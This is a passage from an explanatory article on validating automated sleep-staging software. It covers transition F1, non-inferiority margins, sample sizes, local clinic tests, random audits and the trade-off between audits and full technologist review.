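The boundary error is 40 seconds, the average of 30, 0 and 90. The missed awakening does not affect it. Transition F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 3), or 0.75, because the program matched three of the panel's five changes and added no false ones. A program that smooths away brief awakenings would have a small boundary error but a poor F1, so the testers need both measures.

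Validation studies should also report results for each type of transition. In the PPG test, transition F1 was 56% for changes between wake and light sleep but only 25% for changes between wake and REM, which matter most in narcolepsy. Errors in sleep latency and REM latency should be calculated separately, with no time limit for matching transitions, because the most harmful errors are often an hour or more.

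### Compare whole patients

The patient is the right unit of analysis. A night has about 960 epochs, but they all come from one person, and the FDA warns that ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow. Pooling epochs across patients can also hide a few nights that were scored very badly.

For each patient, the testers would need four versions of the scoring:

- the panel's majority, as the reference;
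- the program's output, unreviewed;
- the program's output after a technologist's full review, as in current practice;
- a manual scoring by a second technologist who is not on the panel.

The FDA advises testing a device and its comparator on the same patients, and measuring how well people perform with the device as well as how well it performs alone.

A sleep physician would then make a diagnosis from each version, with the same medical history each time and without knowing who or what had scored the night. The readings would have to be weeks apart so that the physician does not remember the case. Physicians sometimes change their minds about identical evidence, so they should also read some versions twice. Otherwise, researchers would blame the program for some changes in diagnosis that have nothing to do with scoring.

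The published results should include the range of errors in each clinical number and describe the worst recordings, with the likely cause. Bakker and colleagues came closer to this than most. Somnolyzer's kappa on single recordings ranged from 0.52 to 0.89, while the human scorers' ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. This comparison favors the software, because each recording contributed one kappa for the program and between 5 and 12 for people, and a larger set of values usually has more extremes. A fairer test would compare the program with one second scorer per patient, since that is roughly what a clinic would otherwise have.

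### Set a non-inferiority margin

Human scorers also disagree, so a trial should require a program to be at most slightly worse than a second technologist, rather than to match the panel's diagnosis for every patient. Before the trial, the testers set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss in performance they will accept. The program passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin. The FDA wants companies to set such criteria in advance and justify them clinically, and it generally doesn't accept a main result based on the point estimate alone.

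Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, or three extra changed diagnoses per 100 patients. Let n be the number of patients, b the number whose diagnosis differs from the reference only with the program's scoring, and c the number whose diagnosis differs only with the second technologist's. Then:

difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference.

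| | Trial of 400 patients | Trial of 800 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Changed only with the program (b) | 16 | 32 |
| Changed only with the second technologist (c) | 12 | 24 |
| Difference | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.6 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| Below the 3-point margin | No | Yes |

The program is equally good in both trials, but only the larger one can rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

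The choice of margin is a clinical judgement. Three extra changes per 100 might be acceptable if most of them move a patient without symptoms across an index of 5. The same margin would be hard to defend in narcolepsy, where a wrong diagnosis can lead to years of medication. A claim of non-inferiority means almost nothing without a margin. Bakker and colleagues call Somnolyzer non-inferior on each of their 95 recordings, but their main text gives no margin. Their evidence is that, on every recording, the program agreed with the majority better than at least three of the human scorers did.

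Every version should also be tested against the same comparator. If each update only had to come within 3 points of the previous version, three updates could add up to a 9-point loss.

### What 140 recordings can prove

Suppose that a program produced no wrong diagnosis in 140 patients, about the size of the AASM's certification test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^140. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

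p = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 2.1%

When a study finds no wrong diagnoses, the upper limit on the true error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. A perfect result in 140 patients is therefore compatible with about one wrong diagnosis in every 50. The two-sided 95% interval, which the FDA describes as usual, gives a slightly higher limit of 2.6%.

The limit for a small group of patients is much weaker. If 20 of the 140 had narcolepsy and the program was right about all of them, its failure rate in narcolepsy could still be 14%. A trial has to be several times larger to rule out low failure rates, especially if it allows for a failure or two:

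| Failures in the trial | Patients needed to rule out a rate above 2% | Patients needed to rule out a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 240 | 475 |
| 2 | 315 | 630 |

Requiring zero failures would also reject many good programs. A program with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of scoring 300 patients without a failure.

Trials of this size are expensive. Technicians at a Dutch sleep centre took about 33 minutes to stage a night by hand, so six scorers who each staged 800 nights would need about 2,640 hours in total. A single clinic could hardly afford that, but a regulator, the AASM or a group of clinics could, and the results would be useful to every laboratory that uses the same version of the program on similar patients.

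### Repeat the test in the clinic

A large trial can't guarantee that a program will work on a particular clinic's equipment and patients. Bakker and colleagues reviewed earlier tests of neural networks and found an average kappa of 0.80 in 14 studies with internal testing and 0.70 in 13 studies that used data the network had never seen. The FDA recommends testing at sites that did not supply the development data and suggests that three or more geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Its sample summary sheet for AI devices also includes instructions for a local acceptance test.

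A clinic could start by testing the program on 30 consecutive patients, including those with poor recordings. It would save the program's output for each night, and a technologist would then score the same night by hand without seeing that output. An accredited laboratory could do this without breaking the AASM's rules, because a person would still score every night used in a patient's report.

A sample of 30 patients can expose a serious local problem, but it is too small to confirm a low failure rate. If an unusual electrode placement caused failures in one patient in ten, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If the rate were one in 50, the chance would be 45%.

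A clinic that wants to keep selective review needs to test its reviewers as well. It could have its technologists review archived recordings with a known reference under the planned rule and count how many of the program's errors they correct. This would directly measure how much they over-trust the program. Archived recordings are better for this than current ones because no patient's care depends on whether the reviewer catches the error.

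### Keep checking after review stops

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. The agency's 2025 draft adds that users may be less likely to notice a drop in accuracy when an automated process involves little human interaction. Dropping full review reduces that interaction, so the clinic needs another planned way to check accuracy.

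Random audits, the obvious replacement for full manual review, can be slow to detect a new problem. Suppose a clinic records 1,000 nights a year and a technologist scores 50 of them, about one a week, chosen at random and without seeing the program's output. If a new amplifier raised the share of nights with a wrong clinical result to 10%, the audits would take about ten weeks, on average, to find the first one. By then the program would have scored about 190 nights, 19 of them with a wrong result.

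Simple automatic checks on every recording could give an earlier warning. The clinic could track the share of low-confidence epochs, the share of nights the program rejects, the average minutes of N3 and the number of stage changes per night. A sudden shift in any of these is a good reason to audit more nights, though it doesn't prove that the program is failing, since the patients may have changed. The FDA's draft also suggests that manufacturers monitor changes in input data, patients and user behaviour. But the agency doesn't generally require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) application, so a clinic can't assume that the manufacturer has one.

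Software updates need a separate check, because a change control plan like SleepStageML's lets a company make some changes without a new FDA application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such plans describe how the company will validate each change, but the company's tests can't cover every clinic's equipment and patients. The clinic could run each new version on the recordings from its local trial and list every patient whose latencies, index or diagnosis changed. This takes little time, because the human scoring already exists. The clinic should not give these recordings to the manufacturer, which might train on them, and should add new ones every year to keep up with changes in its patients and equipment.

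The clinic also needs a rule, written in advance, for returning to full review. In 2025 the FDA asked companies and clinics what should trigger closer evaluation and how they respond when performance drops, but it did not propose an answer. The clinic could, for example, return to full review after three failures in any 50 audits. A set of 50 audits would trigger this rule about 8% of the time if the true failure rate were a tolerable 2%, and 89% of the time if it were 10%. Requiring four failures would cut false alarms to about 2% but would catch the 10% rate only 75% of the time.

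The clinic should return to full review immediately, without waiting for the count, after events such as a change of recording equipment, an update that it has not yet checked, or a missed case of early REM sleep in a patient with suspected narcolepsy. It would also need enough technologists with current scoring skills to take over again, and the audits help maintain those skills.

### Weigh the cost of review against its benefit

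The Dutch technicians needed about 25 minutes to check and correct an automatic staging, which comes to 417 hours for 1,000 nights a year. A clinic that stopped full review would still spend about 28 hours on 50 audits and, at two minutes a night, 33 hours checking the first epochs of sleep and REM. It would save about 356 hours a year.

How much that saving costs in patient care depends on how often full review prevents a wrong diagnosis:

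| Wrong diagnoses that full review prevents | Per year | Hours of review for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 patients | 10 | 36 |
| 1 in 500 patients | 2 | 178 |

Most clinics would probably think one correct diagnosis is worth 36 hours of a technologist's time. If it took 178 hours, the technologist might do more good on other work. Zero failures in 140 patients is compatible with the failure rates behind both figures, so certification on that scale can't settle whether to keep full manual review.

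The calculation leaves out three things. A technologist who still has to check breathing events will look through the whole night anyway, which reduces the saving. Review also introduces some errors, which reduces its benefit. Clinics can also choose something between full review and none, such as the suggested edits that Younes tested.

The balance between review time and the risk of harm from errors also differs between patients. For someone with suspected narcolepsy, a technologist needs only a few minutes to closely check the first 15 minutes after sleep onset, when a single scoring error can do the most harm.
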